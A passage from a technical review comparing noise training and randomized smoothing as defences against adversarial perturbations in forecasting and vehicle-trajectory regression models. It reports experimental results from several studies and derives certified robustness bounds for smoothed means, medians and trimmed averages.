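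The C term is awkward because it can be negative without limit. Bishop showed that it disappears at the minimum, to this order of approximation. A sufficiently flexible model with plenty of data predicts nearly the average outcome for each input, so f − y averages to nearly zero, and so does its product with anything that depends only on the input. This leaves the ordinary loss plus σ² times the sum of squared slopes, a penalty that statisticians call a Tikhonov regulariser.

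When the noise added during training is small, the shift caused by averaging drops out of the training problem, and the benefit comes from the penalty on slopes. Averaging at inference causes the shift without adding the penalty. Schumann and colleagues found that smoothing sometimes improves accuracy on clean data and, citing Bishop, suggest that it acts as a form of regularisation. However, the improvement they report came from a vehicle model smoothed only at inference, which Bishop's result does not cover. A more direct explanation would be that averaging removed some harmful irregularities from the model.

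A developer could skip the noise and add the slope penalty to the loss directly. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) recommends explicit regularisation over the alternatives, including training with noise, for most practical purposes. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) points out that a model trained with noise must process many more examples before the randomness averages out. But noise is very easy to add to an existing training program, whereas a slope penalty requires the program to differentiate the model's own derivatives.

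The two also stop being equivalent when the noise is large. In the sine example, the slope at x = 0 is 3, so Bishop's approximation puts the variance at 0.2² × 3² = 0.36. The true variance is about 0.04. The approximation extends the steep slope across the whole range of the noise, but the ripple changes direction well within that range.

### When the two give the same curve

When the noise is larger, many different clean inputs x could have produced the noisy input z = x + e that the model receives during training. A very flexible model trained to minimise squared error would learn to predict the average outcome over those clean inputs, weighted by how likely each one is given z.

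If the clean inputs are spread evenly over a wide range, the likelihood depends only on the distance from z, so the best prediction is the true outcome averaged over normal noise around z. Reed and colleagues describe the effective target as the convolution of the actual target with the noise density. A flexible model trained this way on sin x + 0.1 sin 20x learns 0.980 sin x with almost no ripple. Averaging at inference produces the same function from an ordinary model that has learned the original perfectly. Using noise in both training and inference smooths the function twice, so the signal keeps 96% of its height instead of 98%.

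Real inputs are rarely spread evenly. Suppose they follow a standard normal distribution, the outcome equals the input, and the noise has σ = 0.5. If the model receives a noisy value of 2, the clean value was probably lower, because values are more common near zero. The best guess is 1.6, so a model trained with noise learns to multiply its input by 0.8. Averaging at inference does not account for how common each input is, so a model that returns its input unchanged still returns 2 on average for an input of 2.

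### A linear model shows the difference

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. Averaging its predictions over zero-mean noise leaves them unchanged in expectation, because E[w · (x + e)] = w · x. Averaging over a finite number of noisy copies of the input adds a little sampling error. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier likewise returns the same classifier.

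Noise training does change a linear model. The variance of w · (x + e) is σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the training loss becomes

average of (w · x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. For a linear model, the equivalence is exact at any noise level because there is no curvature to approximate.

Suppose a linear model has two inputs that both equal the same signal s, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its target is also s. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict perfectly on clean data. Ordinary training could settle on weights of 1 and 0, depending on where it starts. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can then shift the first input by 0.5, which moves every prediction by 0.5 and gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Averaging predictions over random noise at inference does not reduce this error.

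Noise training with σ = 0.5 minimises (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.25(w₁² + w₂²). The two weights are equal by symmetry, and each is 4/9, or about 0.444, at the minimum. The worst attack can now move the prediction by only 0.5 × √(0.444² + 0.444²) = 0.314.

The weights add up to 0.889, so the model now underestimates the signal even on clean data. The worst attack adds to this error by moving the prediction further in the same direction, which makes the squared error (0.111|s| + 0.314)², or 0.167 on average.

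| Model | Weights | Clean error | Largest movement | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, ordinary training | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same model, averaged at inference | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two inputs, noise training | 0.444 and 0.444 | 0.012 | 0.314 | 0.167 |
| Two inputs, even split | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.125 |
| One input, ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
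| One input, noise training | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.328 |

(The errors are mean squared errors, and the figures for averaging assume enough copies to make the sampling error negligible.)

Noise training splits this model's weight evenly between the inputs, which helps, but also shrinks the total weight, which hurts in this case. Splitting without shrinking would reduce the attacked error to 0.125. Training with less noise (σ = 0.1) comes close, with weights of 0.498 each and an attacked error of 0.127 under the same attack budget of 0.5. The best noise level for training need not match the size of the attack. Even a tiny amount of noise favours the even split here because the inputs are exact duplicates. If the second input were a less reliable copy of the first, it would take more noise to make the model use it.

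With a single input, the weight can't be split across several inputs, so noise training can make the prediction less sensitive only by shrinking the weight, in this case to 0.8. The attack then moves the prediction by 0.4 instead of 0.5, but the attacked error rises from 0.25 to 0.328. Of that, 0.16 is the squared movement, 0.04 is the clean error, and the remaining 0.128 arises because the attack adds to the model's existing error. For this signal, slightly reducing the weight would lower the attacked error only if the attack budget were above about 0.8, the average size of the signal.

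The benefit of splitting also depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. If the attacker may change each of the two inputs by up to 0.5, as under the maximum norm, dividing the weight between them gives no protection, because the attacker can push both in the same direction. The original weights of 1 and 0 still give an attacked error of 0.25, while the noise-trained weights give 0.289. Many of the attacks on forecasters and vehicle models have a fixed limit of this kind for each reading or position.

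A forecaster falls between these cases. Neighbouring readings in a demand series carry much of the same information, so training can shift some weight from one to another. A car's last position is harder to replace, and a model that must rely on it benefits less from noise training.

### Why defenders combine them

A smoothed prediction is an average of the base model's outputs on noisy inputs, so it can be accurate only if those outputs are accurate on average. A model trained on clean data may never have seen inputs like these. Cohen and colleagues note that when an input has many values, Gaussian noise almost always moves it far from where it started. For a series of T readings, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√T, even though most individual readings change only modestly.

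In Yoon and colleagues' experiments on traffic data, the model takes 96 values as context, and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 relative to each value. The noise has a typical length of about 4.9 on the scale used for attack budgets, which go up to only 1.4, but its standard deviation in any one direction is still 0.5. A model can sometimes tolerate far more random noise than adversarial perturbation because an attacker can put the whole perturbation in the most damaging direction, while random noise is spread across all 96 dimensions and little of it falls in that direction.

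The base model still has to tolerate the noise. Multiplying a reading by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a 2.3% chance of changing its sign. On average, about two of the 96 traffic values would become negative, which is impossible in real traffic data. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend training the base model with noise to prepare it, then smoothing at inference.

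The loss formula supports this combination. If the noise has the same distribution at both stages, noise training minimises (g(x) − y)² + Var[f(x + e)]. Averaging n copies at inference leaves the first term unchanged and divides the variance by n, giving an expected squared error of (g(x) − y)² + Var[f(x + e)]/n. This result applies to the smoothed prediction on clean inputs, and it does not guarantee that the combination will beat noise training alone, which predicts from the raw input. Cohen and colleagues match the two noise levels, as the argument requires, but Yoon and colleagues use 0.1 in training and, on three of their four datasets, 0.5 at inference. Their base model therefore still makes most of its predictions on inputs far noisier than those it was trained on.

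## What happens in experiments when noise is used in training, at inference or in both?

Yoon and colleagues tested the same forecaster without noise, with noise in training only, with noise at inference only, and with both, which separates the effects of noise in training and at inference. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, did not test smoothing at inference only. Their results show what it adds to a model trained with noise, but not what it does alone. Schumann and colleagues did not test noise in training only, so they could measure the effect of adding noise training to a smoothed model but could not tell whether smoothing at inference was needed.

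The terms used by Liu and colleagues can also mislead. They call training with noise "data augmentation", and their "randomized smoothing" adds noise at inference to a base model that was also trained on noisy inputs.

### Noise in training only

Yoon and colleagues trained DeepAR on four public datasets: exchange rates, daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, hourly road traffic and hourly electricity use. The model takes as input a history four times as long as the period it forecasts, for example 96 hours to predict the next 24. The training noise had a standard deviation of 10% of each value.

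The team used the attack designed by Dang-Nhu and colleagues, aimed at either the first or the last step of the forecast. For each attack budget, they ran it with several targets and settings and recorded the largest error. With the largest budget, 1.4, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each of 96 readings by 14%.

The table gives the normalised deviation from the true outcome at the last forecast step, averaged over ten runs. Each cell lists the clean error, then the error under budgets of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4.

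| Dataset | No noise | Inference only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Rate | 0.036 / 0.111 / 0.210 / 0.243 | 0.043 / 0.099 / 0.192 / 0.230 | 0.022 / 0.025 / 0.117 / 0.215 | 0.023 / 0.026 / 0.099 / 0.191 |
| M4-Daily | 0.062 / 0.162 / 0.376 / 0.442 | 0.065 / 0.141 / 0.327 / 0.392 | 0.056 / 0.074 / 0.219 / 0.493 | 0.055 / 0.075 / 0.194 / 0.415 |
| Traffic | 0.183 / 0.261 / 0.435 / 0.561 | 0.229 / 0.267 / 0.389 / 0.491 | 0.179 / 0.240 / 0.378 / 0.505 | 0.213 / 0.245 / 0.348 / 0.464 |
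| Electricity | 0.093 / 0.196 / 0.403 / 0.538 | 0.093 / 0.195 / 0.401 / 0.537 | 0.086 / 0.158 / 0.306 / 0.423 | 0.086 / 0.157 / 0.307 / 0.422 |

Training with noise lowered the error under attack in 53 of 56 comparisons, often by a lot. The comparisons covered all datasets, attack budgets and both attacked steps. On exchange rates, a noise-trained model had a lower error under an attack of 0.4 than the plain model had on clean data.

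All three exceptions occurred under strong attacks. On M4-Daily, noise training raised the error from 0.442 to 0.493 at an attack budget of 1.4. On Traffic, it made almost no difference to the error at the first step at budgets of 1.2 and 1.4. The training noise was probably too small to prepare a model for these attacks. Its standard deviation in any one direction is 0.1, so an attack of size 1.4 moves the input about fourteen times as far in the attacker's chosen direction as a typical random draw does.

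Noise training also tended to improve forecasts on clean data, which surprised the team. Over the whole forecast period, normalised deviation fell from 0.024 to 0.018 on exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 on Traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 on Electricity. But the error for the next day's forecast rose from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates and from 0.018 to 0.027 on M4-Daily. A likely reason is that tomorrow's exchange rate is usually very close to today's, but a model trained on noisy readings puts less weight on the latest one and more on earlier days.

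Yoon and colleagues did not test noise on the inputs and noise on the outcomes separately, so it is also unclear which helped. They cite theoretical work in which noisy outcomes alone lead training towards models that generalise well.

Liu and colleagues studied attacks on DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts several related series together. The attacker tries to halve or double the forecast for one series by altering the histories of up to nine others, but not its own. Each reading can change by as much as half the largest value in the history. One attack runs PGD on the other series, then keeps only the changes to those it altered most. The second, a probabilistic attack, learns a distribution of perturbations and samples from it, so the limit on the number of altered series holds only on average. The team reports the larger of the errors from trying to halve and double the forecast.

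The next table gives weighted quantile loss, averaged over nine quantile levels. Each cell lists the loss on clean data, then with three series altered, then with seven. The attack targets the first forecast hour in the Traffic row and the last step in the other rows. The Taxi data are counts of taxi rides in New York, and the Wiki data are counts of Wikipedia page views.

| Dataset and attack | No noise | Training only | Both |
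|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, PGD | 0.285 / 0.456 / 0.669 | 0.229 / 0.366 / 0.708 | 0.218 / 0.376 / 0.707 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.291 / 0.725 / 0.999 | 0.237 / 0.574 / 0.827 | 0.224 / 0.458 / 1.010 |
| Wiki, PGD | 0.165 / 0.277 / 0.517 | 0.087 / 0.223 / 0.429 | 0.080 / 0.226 / 0.411 |
| Wiki, probabilistic | 0.175 / 0.408 / 0.655 | 0.084 / 0.310 / 0.394 | 0.083 / 0.226 / 0.266 |
| Taxi, PGD | 1.214 / 1.639 / 2.370 | 1.214 / 1.681 / 2.371 | 1.257 / 1.650 / 2.345 |
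| Taxi, probabilistic | 1.212 / 1.566 / 2.292 | 1.253 / 1.545 / 1.734 | 1.224 / 1.557 / 1.837 |
| Traffic, PGD | 0.273 / 0.378 / 0.536 | 0.283 / 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.269 / 0.330 / 0.436 |

The team ran each attack with one, three, five, seven and nine altered series. Noise training lowered the loss in 28 of these 35 comparisons. It helped most on Wiki, where it also roughly halved the loss on clean data, and had almost no effect against PGD on Taxi. On Electricity it sometimes increased the loss, for example from 0.436 to 0.592 when the probabilistic attack altered a single series.

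Small differences in this table mean little. Each score covers one series at one forecast step, though for Traffic this is true only of the first hour. The clean losses for a given dataset and model should be the same in both attack rows because they are measured without an attack, but they differ by up to 6%.

### Noise at inference only

Averaging alone helped Yoon and colleagues' forecasters much less than noise training did. On the three datasets where they used a noise level of 0.5, averaging reduced the error under attack by a statistically significant amount in 37 of 42 comparisons, but never by more than about 17%. The other five comparisons all had attack budgets of 0.6 or less. At the last step on M4-Daily, with a budget of 0.6, averaging cut the error by 15% and noise training cut it by 66%. On Electricity, where the noise level was only 0.1, averaging made no significant difference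 under any attack.

These modest gains came with higher error on clean data. The paper suggests this increase may be slight at small budgets, but averaging raised the clean error on Traffic by 34% at the first step and 25% at the last.

The test was reasonably demanding because the attacker took the smoothing into account. According to the appendix, the team used sample paths from the smoothed model to compute both the attack and the forecasts.

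On vehicle paths, averaging produced far larger gains but also far worse failures. Schumann and colleagues tested Trajectron++ and a newer trajectory model, ADAPT, on two datasets. L-GAP comes from a driving simulator, and its attacker turns left across the path of an oncoming self-driving vehicle. rounD comes from German roundabouts, where the attacker enters in front of the self-driving vehicle. They limited attacks to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre, and added either position noise of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre to the attacker's recorded path or control noise of roughly equivalent size.

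Each cell below gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres on clean data, under the 0.25-metre attack and under the 1-metre attack, for a noise level of 0.25 metres. rounD is the only dataset on which the team trained models with noise.

| Noise | L-GAP, Trajectron++ | L-GAP, ADAPT | rounD, Trajectron++ | rounD, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 / 0.66 / 2.06 | 1.17 / 1.87 / 2.95 | 0.12 / 4.99 / 6.34 | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.75 |
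| Positions, inference only | 0.47 / 0.64 / 2.02 | 1.42 / 1.62 / 2.72 | 0.34 / 1.41 / 2.71 | 1.50 / 1.58 / 1.64 |
| Controls, inference only | 0.64 / 0.75 / 2.56 | 1.16 / 1.51 / 1.43 | 0.53 / 2.82 / 4.88 | 0.49 / 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Positions, both | – | – | 0.30 / 1.17 / 1.72 | 1.17 / 1.19 / 1.21 |
| Controls, both | – | – | 0.38 / 0.49 / 1.10 | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.69 |

At the roundabouts, a 25-centimetre attack multiplied the error of undefended Trajectron++ by 43. Position noise at inference cut the error under attack by 72%. On L-GAP, control noise halved ADAPT's error under the 1-metre attack without changing its clean error.

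The wrong kind of noise can increase error more than an attack does. Position noise raised ADAPT's clean error at the roundabouts to 1.50 metres, twice the undefended model's error under the strongest attack. Control noise at the highest level, 1 metre, raised the error of Trajectron++ under the 0.25-metre attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. Across all 72 combinations of model, dataset, noise setting and attack strength, inference noise lowered the error under attack in only about half.

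For ADAPT, control noise worked better than position noise, as Schumann and colleagues had expected. For Trajectron++ at inference, position noise usually worked better, possibly because their formula for it doesn't change velocities, which Trajectron++ takes as input. They also warn that the two noise scales may not be comparable.

The paper's abstract describes consistent gains in robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings", which is more favourable than these results. The evidence for consistent gains comes from one setting per model, position noise of 0.25 metres for Trajectron++ and control noise of 0.25 metres for ADAPT. Those two settings lowered the error in all twelve attack tests. They also maintained or slightly improved clean accuracy for three of the four pairs of model and dataset, but the clean error nearly tripled for Trajectron++ at the roundabouts.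 The results section mentions this exception, but the abstract and conclusion do not.

An extra 22 centimetres of error may be acceptable if it avoids an error of 5 metres, and the smoothed model was still more accurate on clean data than ADAPT. The harder problem for a defender is choosing the noise. The team identified the two good settings from the same results it used to judge them, and a defender who had to choose in advance could easily pick a bad one.

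The paper defines the attack by the prediction model's error, but it also does not state whether the attacker computed gradients through the smoothing. One result suggests that the attacker did not. With position noise of 1 metre, ADAPT's error on L-GAP was 6.58 metres on clean data and 5.72 metres under the 1-metre attack, so the attack made the smoothed model more accurate. The attacker may instead have targeted the smoothed model but been misled by a noisy gradient estimated from only 20 copies. Either way, the attack was weaker than it could have been, and the results probably overstate how well the defence works.

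### Adding averaging to noise training

Yoon and colleagues found that adding averaging to a noise-trained model helped against strong attacks. The combination beat noise training alone in every comparison at budgets of 1.0 and above on exchange rates and M4-Daily, and at 0.8 and above on Traffic. At the last step, under budgets of 1.0 and 1.4, averaging cut the error of noise-trained models on these datasets by 8% to 16%, about as much as it did for plain models (5% to 13%). The two forms of noise therefore seem to give partly separate protection.

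Adding averaging at inference to noise training did not help against weak attacks. On Traffic, averaging raised the noise-trained model's clean error from 0.179 to 0.213, and its error stayed higher than without averaging until the attack budget reached 0.6. On Electricity, the only dataset where training and inference used the same noise level (0.1), the combination did about as well as noise training alone.

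Liu and colleagues also used a noise level of 0.1 at both stages, so the last two columns of their table differ only in the averaging. On Traffic, the losses in these columns differed by less than 6% in five of six comparisons, and averaging helped at some attack sizes and hurt at others. On Electricity, averaging cut the loss from 0.574 to 0.458 when the probabilistic attack altered three series, but raised it from 0.827 to 1.010 when the attack altered seven, slightly worse than the 0.999 with no defence. On Wiki, averaging nearly halved the loss, from 0.514 to 0.275, when the same attack altered nine series.

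The same averaging helps a lot in one case and hurts in another for no obvious reason, and some of this variation probably comes from the attack. On Wiki, the smoothed model's loss was 0.198 when the probabilistic attack altered one series and 0.171 when it altered five. An attacker allowed to alter five series could have done more harm by altering only one, so the five-series attack cannot have been close to the worst possible.

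It is also unclear which model the team attacked. Their attack algorithms start from a trained forecaster and contain no step that adds smoothing noise. If the perturbations were computed on the base model alone, the smoothed results are too favourable, because perturbations can be much weaker against a model other than the one they were computed on. In another of the team's experiments, perturbations computed on DeepAR raised DeepVAR's loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while perturbations computed on DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390. The attack should weaken less between a base model and its smoothed version, which resemble each other far more than DeepAR and DeepVAR do.

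The noise level explains part of the disagreement between the studies. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 0.3 on Electricity, under PGD, their results resembled Yoon and colleagues'. Averaging cut the noise-trained model's loss by 4% to 11% when the attacker altered three or more series, but raised it from 0.296 to 0.346 when the attacker altered only one. A noise level of 0.1 seems too low for averaging to change the loss much.

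The gains were most consistent with Informer, a newer forecaster that predicts single values instead of a distribution. Liu and colleagues tested it on the Traffic dataset, and the table gives its mean squared error on clean data and with five or nine altered series.

| Forecast length | No noise | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.055 / 0.339 / 1.314 | 0.051 / 0.262 / 0.829 | 0.049 / 0.255 / 0.808 |
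| 168 hours | 0.359 / 0.606 / 1.214 | 0.377 / 0.598 / 1.294 | 0.343 / 0.552 / 1.234 |

Adding averaging to noise training lowered the error in all twelve comparisons, by 2% to 5% for the 24-hour forecast and by 5% to 9% for the 168-hour forecast. But averaging helped at least as much on clean data as under the strongest attack, so it looks more like a small general gain in accuracy than a defence. For the 24-hour forecast, nearly all the protection came from noise training, which cut the error by 37% when nine series were altered. For the 168-hour forecast, noise training gave little protection with or without averaging, and both versions did slightly worse than no defence when nine series were altered.

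### Adding noise training to averaging

The reverse comparison tests whether training with noise helps a model that is already smoothed at inference. It clearly helped Trajectron++ at the roundabouts. Under the weakest attack, noise training cut the error from 2.82 to 0.49 metres with control noise of 0.25 metres, and from 10.60 to 0.89 metres with control noise of 1 metre. The base model evidently predicted poorly from noisy versions of the attacked paths, and training corrected this. The base model already handled position noise better, so training reduced the error less, from 1.41 to 1.17 metres.

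Schumann and colleagues did not run the noise-trained model on raw inputs, so we don't know how much of the 0.49 metres is due to the averaging. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit usually came from noise training. If that were also true here, a defender could get most of the benefit by running the noise-trained model once per prediction instead of 20 times.

For ADAPT, the result depended on the kind of noise. Training with position noise lowered the error under the weakest attack from 1.58 to 1.19 metres, still well above the 0.66 of the undefended model. Training with control noise made ADAPT worse at every noise level and under every attack. At a noise level of 0.25 metres, its clean error rose from 0.49 to 0.65, and at 1 metre it rose from 0.79 to 1.92. The paper does not explain why. ADAPT already handled control noise well without training on it, so the training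 may have had little to improve, while the noise may have hidden detail that the model needed to learn from.

Noise training reduced the error of Yoon and colleagues' smoothed forecasters in 52 of 56 attack comparisons. The other four again involved strong attacks. For example, at the first step on Traffic, with an attack budget of 1.4, the error was 0.492 with averaging alone, 0.580 with noise training alone and 0.531 using both.

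### Resisting one manipulated reading

A forecaster in daily use keeps receiving new readings, and an attacker may control only the latest. Yoon and colleagues designed a different form of inference noise for this case. It leaves the original history unchanged and adds noise to the new reading and to the model's own earlier predictions, which DeepAR feeds back as inputs. At each future step, the model makes many predictions from differently noised versions of these values. The mean of those predictions becomes the forecast for that step and an input to the next.

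To test this, the team multiplied the true next value by a factor between 0.1 and 10 and gave it to the model as a new observation. They then measured how far the new forecast was from the one the model had made before this observation. This attack involves no optimisation, so it does not matter whether the attacker knows about the smoothing.

When they doubled the new exchange rate, the plain model's forecast moved by 0.150 in normalised deviation. Adding noise to the future inputs at inference reduced this to 0.101, training with noise reduced it to 0.036, and doing both reduced it to 0.034. When they multiplied the rate by ten, the four figures were 0.391, 0.347, 0.190 and 0.178. Here too, noise training accounted for most of the improvement, and inference noise added a little against the largest manipulations. On Traffic, where they used much weaker inference noise, its effect was barely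 visible. On Electricity, inference noise made the forecast less stable when the false reading was too low, and more stable only when the reading was far too high.

The inference noise also made forecasts less stable when the new reading was true. On exchange rates, a true observation moved the plain model's forecast by 0.003 and the smoothed model's by 0.024. Because the score measures stability, a model does well by giving little weight to the latest reading. This is appropriate when a spike in demand is false, but the experiment includes no real spikes, so it doesn't measure how much forecasts suffer when the model underreacts to one.

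## What can be proved about a smoothed prediction?

A certificate limits how far the smoothed prediction can move under any perturbation up to a stated size, whereas the experiments so far tested defences only against particular attacks. It guarantees stability but not accuracy.

The certificates all rely on the overlap between the noisy copies of an input before and after an attack. The noisy copies of an input x form a cloud centred on x, and an attacker who adds δ moves that centre. If δ is short compared with the noise level σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the base model receives much the same inputs as before, in slightly different proportions.

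### The mean needs a limit on the outputs

Let d be the Euclidean length of δ, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The old and new clouds differ in a fraction 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 of their probability. The damage is greatest if the base model returns its highest possible value wherever the attack makes noisy inputs more common, and its lowest everywhere else. If the outputs span a range R, the mean therefore moves by at most

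R · (2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1)

With R = 100, σ = 1 and d = 0.5, the bound is 19.7. The mean moves by exactly this much when the base model has a single step halfway between x and x + δ, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the model.

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) needed certificates for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around the objects in an image. They give a version of this bound that also uses where the mean lies in the range. On a scale from 0 to 100, with the same σ and d, a mean of 50 can rise to at most 69.1, and a mean of 5 to at most 12.6. They object that the strength of the guarantee then depends on where in the range the prediction lies. The bound also doesn't depend on how much the noisy outputs vary.

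Without a limit on the outputs, the bound is infinite. Suppose a base model returns 100,000 whenever the noise pushes the input at least 4 units in the direction of the attack, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1, about 0.003% of noisy inputs go that far, and the mean is 3.2. After an attack with d = 0.5, the noise needs to push the input only 3.5 units, so the share rises to 0.023% and the mean to 23.3. If the model returned a million instead of 100,000, the mean would shift by about 200 rather than 20. Sampling is unlikely to reveal the problem, because 1,000 noisy copies all return 0 about 97% of the time.

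A developer can impose a range by clipping the outputs, for example at the capacity of an electricity grid, but a wide range still gives a weak bound.

### The median ignores rare extremes

Chiang and colleagues solved this by returning the median of the noisy outputs instead of the mean. They prove that the median on the attacked input lies between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs on the clean input. With σ = 1 and d = 0.5, these are the 30.9% and 69.1% quantiles. If the noisy outputs on the clean input follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, these quantiles lie 2 below and 2 above the median, so the attack can move the median by at most 2, compared with the bound of 19.7 for the mean.

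The proof replaces the regression problem with a yes-or-no question: is the output below some threshold? The share of noisy outputs below the threshold is a mean of zeros and ones, so a bound for means with a range of 1 applies. If that share is p on the clean input, then on the attacked input it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Suppose the normal outputs in the example are centred on 50, so that 69.1% of them are below 52. Since Φ⁻¹(0.691) is 0.5, the share under attack is at least Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50%. At least half of the outputs are still below 52, so the median cannot exceed 52. The same argument gives the lower limit of 48.

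In the example with rare outputs of 100,000, the median and both quantiles are 0, and the certificate correctly shows that the median will not move.

The bound is useful even when a defender does not know whether an input has already been attacked, which is usually the case. The distance between the clean and attacked inputs is the same in both directions, so quantiles computed on the received input also limit where the median for the clean input can be.

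Certified bounds can support decisions that depend on a threshold. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply median smoothing to the fraction of watermark bits that a decoder recovers from an image. If the lower bound on that fraction is above the detection threshold, no perturbation within the budget can remove the watermark. A defender could similarly check whether the certified range for a car's predicted position stays within the lane.

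The guarantees can be weak. Chiang and colleagues smoothed YOLOv3, a standard object detector, with σ = 0.25 and certified it against perturbations of length 0.36. Smoothing lowered average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, from 49% to 32% on clean images. The certified score, which counts only boxes guaranteed to overlap the true one sufficiently under any allowed attack, was about 4%. The attack they ran lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1%. They conclude that the bound is probably loose, although their attack used just 20 steps and five noisy samples per gradient.

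### Estimating the quantiles

The theorem concerns exact quantiles, but the defender can only estimate them from a finite number of noisy outputs. If 1,000 outputs are sorted from lowest to highest, the 692nd is a natural estimate of the 69.1% quantile. That estimate could be too low by chance, so the defender uses a higher output as the upper bound.

The jth output is at least as high as the true p quantile if fewer than j of the n outputs fall below that quantile. For a continuous output, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The defender therefore chooses the smallest j for which

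P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ j − 1)

reaches the required confidence. With n = 1,000, p = 0.691 and a confidence of 99.5%, this is about the 730th output. The corresponding lower bound is the 271st, and both bounds hold together with at least 99% confidence. In the example with normal outputs, the certified shift rises from 2 to about 2.5. With 10,000 copies it would be about 2.1.

This confidence accounts only for randomness in the noise samples. If the bounds are valid, they hold for every perturbation within the budget. The calculation works for any distribution of outputs, including one with rare extremes. However, the certificate applies to the exact median, while the deployed model returns a sample median, which has an error of about 0.16 here with 1,000 copies.

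Larger perturbations need more copies because the relevant quantiles are closer to the extremes. At d = 2σ they are the 2.3% and 97.7% quantiles, and 99% confidence takes at least about 230 copies, with the lowest and highest outputs as the bounds. At d = 3σ it takes about 3,900. The 20 copies that Schumann and colleagues used for vehicle paths would be enough only up to about 0.73σ. Chiang and colleagues drew 2,000 copies per image and set the confidence for each bound at 99.999%.

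### The chance of an acceptable output

Sometimes a user cares less about the size of the shift than about whether the output stays acceptable. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user define a range of acceptable outputs and a probability P with which the output must stay in it. If at least a share p of the noisy outputs is acceptable on the clean input, a single noisy prediction remains acceptable with probability P for any perturbation of length up to

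σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

This length is the certified radius. If the noisy outputs are normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 4, and the user accepts anything from 42 to 58, then p is 95.4%. If the user demands a probability of P = 80% and σ = 1, the radius is 0.85. If the user demands more than 95.4%, there is no certificate, because even the clean input does not meet the requirement.

The base model's outputs don't need an overall limit here, since an output of 60 and an output of a million both count as unacceptable. For a model with several outputs, such as a path of six positions, the method takes the smallest of their radii. It guarantees the probability for each position separately, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the whole path is acceptable.

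This first theorem covers one noisy prediction at a time. Extending it to an average is harder because one extreme output can pull the average out of the acceptable range. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues show that the average approaches a normal distribution as the number of copies grows, and they derive a guarantee for models with bounded outputs. They also derive a guarantee that holds for a finite number of copies if users accept a discount on the range of valid outputs.

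Trimming reduces the influence of extreme outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) smooth with an α-trimming filter, which sorts the noisy outputs, discards a share α at each end and averages the rest. The result is the mean when α = 0 and becomes the median as α approaches 0.5.

Suppose that under the worst attack, each of 100 noisy outputs has an 80% chance of being acceptable, and that α is 0.35. If no more than 35 outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes all of them, however extreme they are, and the average of the rest must be acceptable. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of this is above 99.9%, so the guarantee for the trimmed average is much stronger than the 80% guarantee for a single output.

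The α-smoothing paper tests its method on models that estimate a camera's position from a photograph. It claims to be the first to certify deep regression models with unbounded outputs by randomised smoothing, but the median bound of Chiang and colleagues already covered such outputs.

### Using the variance and the slope

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that both methods centre the acceptable range on the base model's output, although the defender deploys the smoothed model. Centring the range on the smoothed prediction would invalidate both methods' proofs. A defender who relies on the smoothed mean needs to know how far an attack can move it, and Zhang and Frank's certificate bounds that distance.

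They first use the variance C of the noisy outputs. For each noisy input, let w be its probability density in the attacked cloud divided by its density in the clean cloud. The shift in the mean is then

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f(x + e) − g(x)) · (w − 1)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the noisy outputs times the standard deviation of w:

shift ≤ √C · √(exp(d²/σ²) − 1)

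Zhang and Frank reach the same result through the calculus of variations, which also identifies the worst possible base model. Solving for d gives a certified radius of σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C)) for an output tolerance τ. In the running example, C = 16 and d = 0.5, so the shift is at most 2.13. The outputs don't need a fixed range, but their variance must be finite.

The second certificate adds the slope of the smoothed model in its steepest direction, G. Part of the variance, σ²G², comes from this slope, and Zhang and Frank bound its effect separately from that of the rest:

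shift ≤ d · G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(d²/σ²) − 1 − d²/σ²)

The first term is the change along a straight line. The second covers the rest of the change, which is small when d is small compared with σ. With G = 1, the bound in the example falls from 2.13 to 1.21.

The table shows how the limits on the shift grow with the length of the perturbation, with σ = 1 in every case.

| Smoothed prediction and known facts | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
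|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, outputs span 100 | 19.7 | 38.3 | 68.3 |
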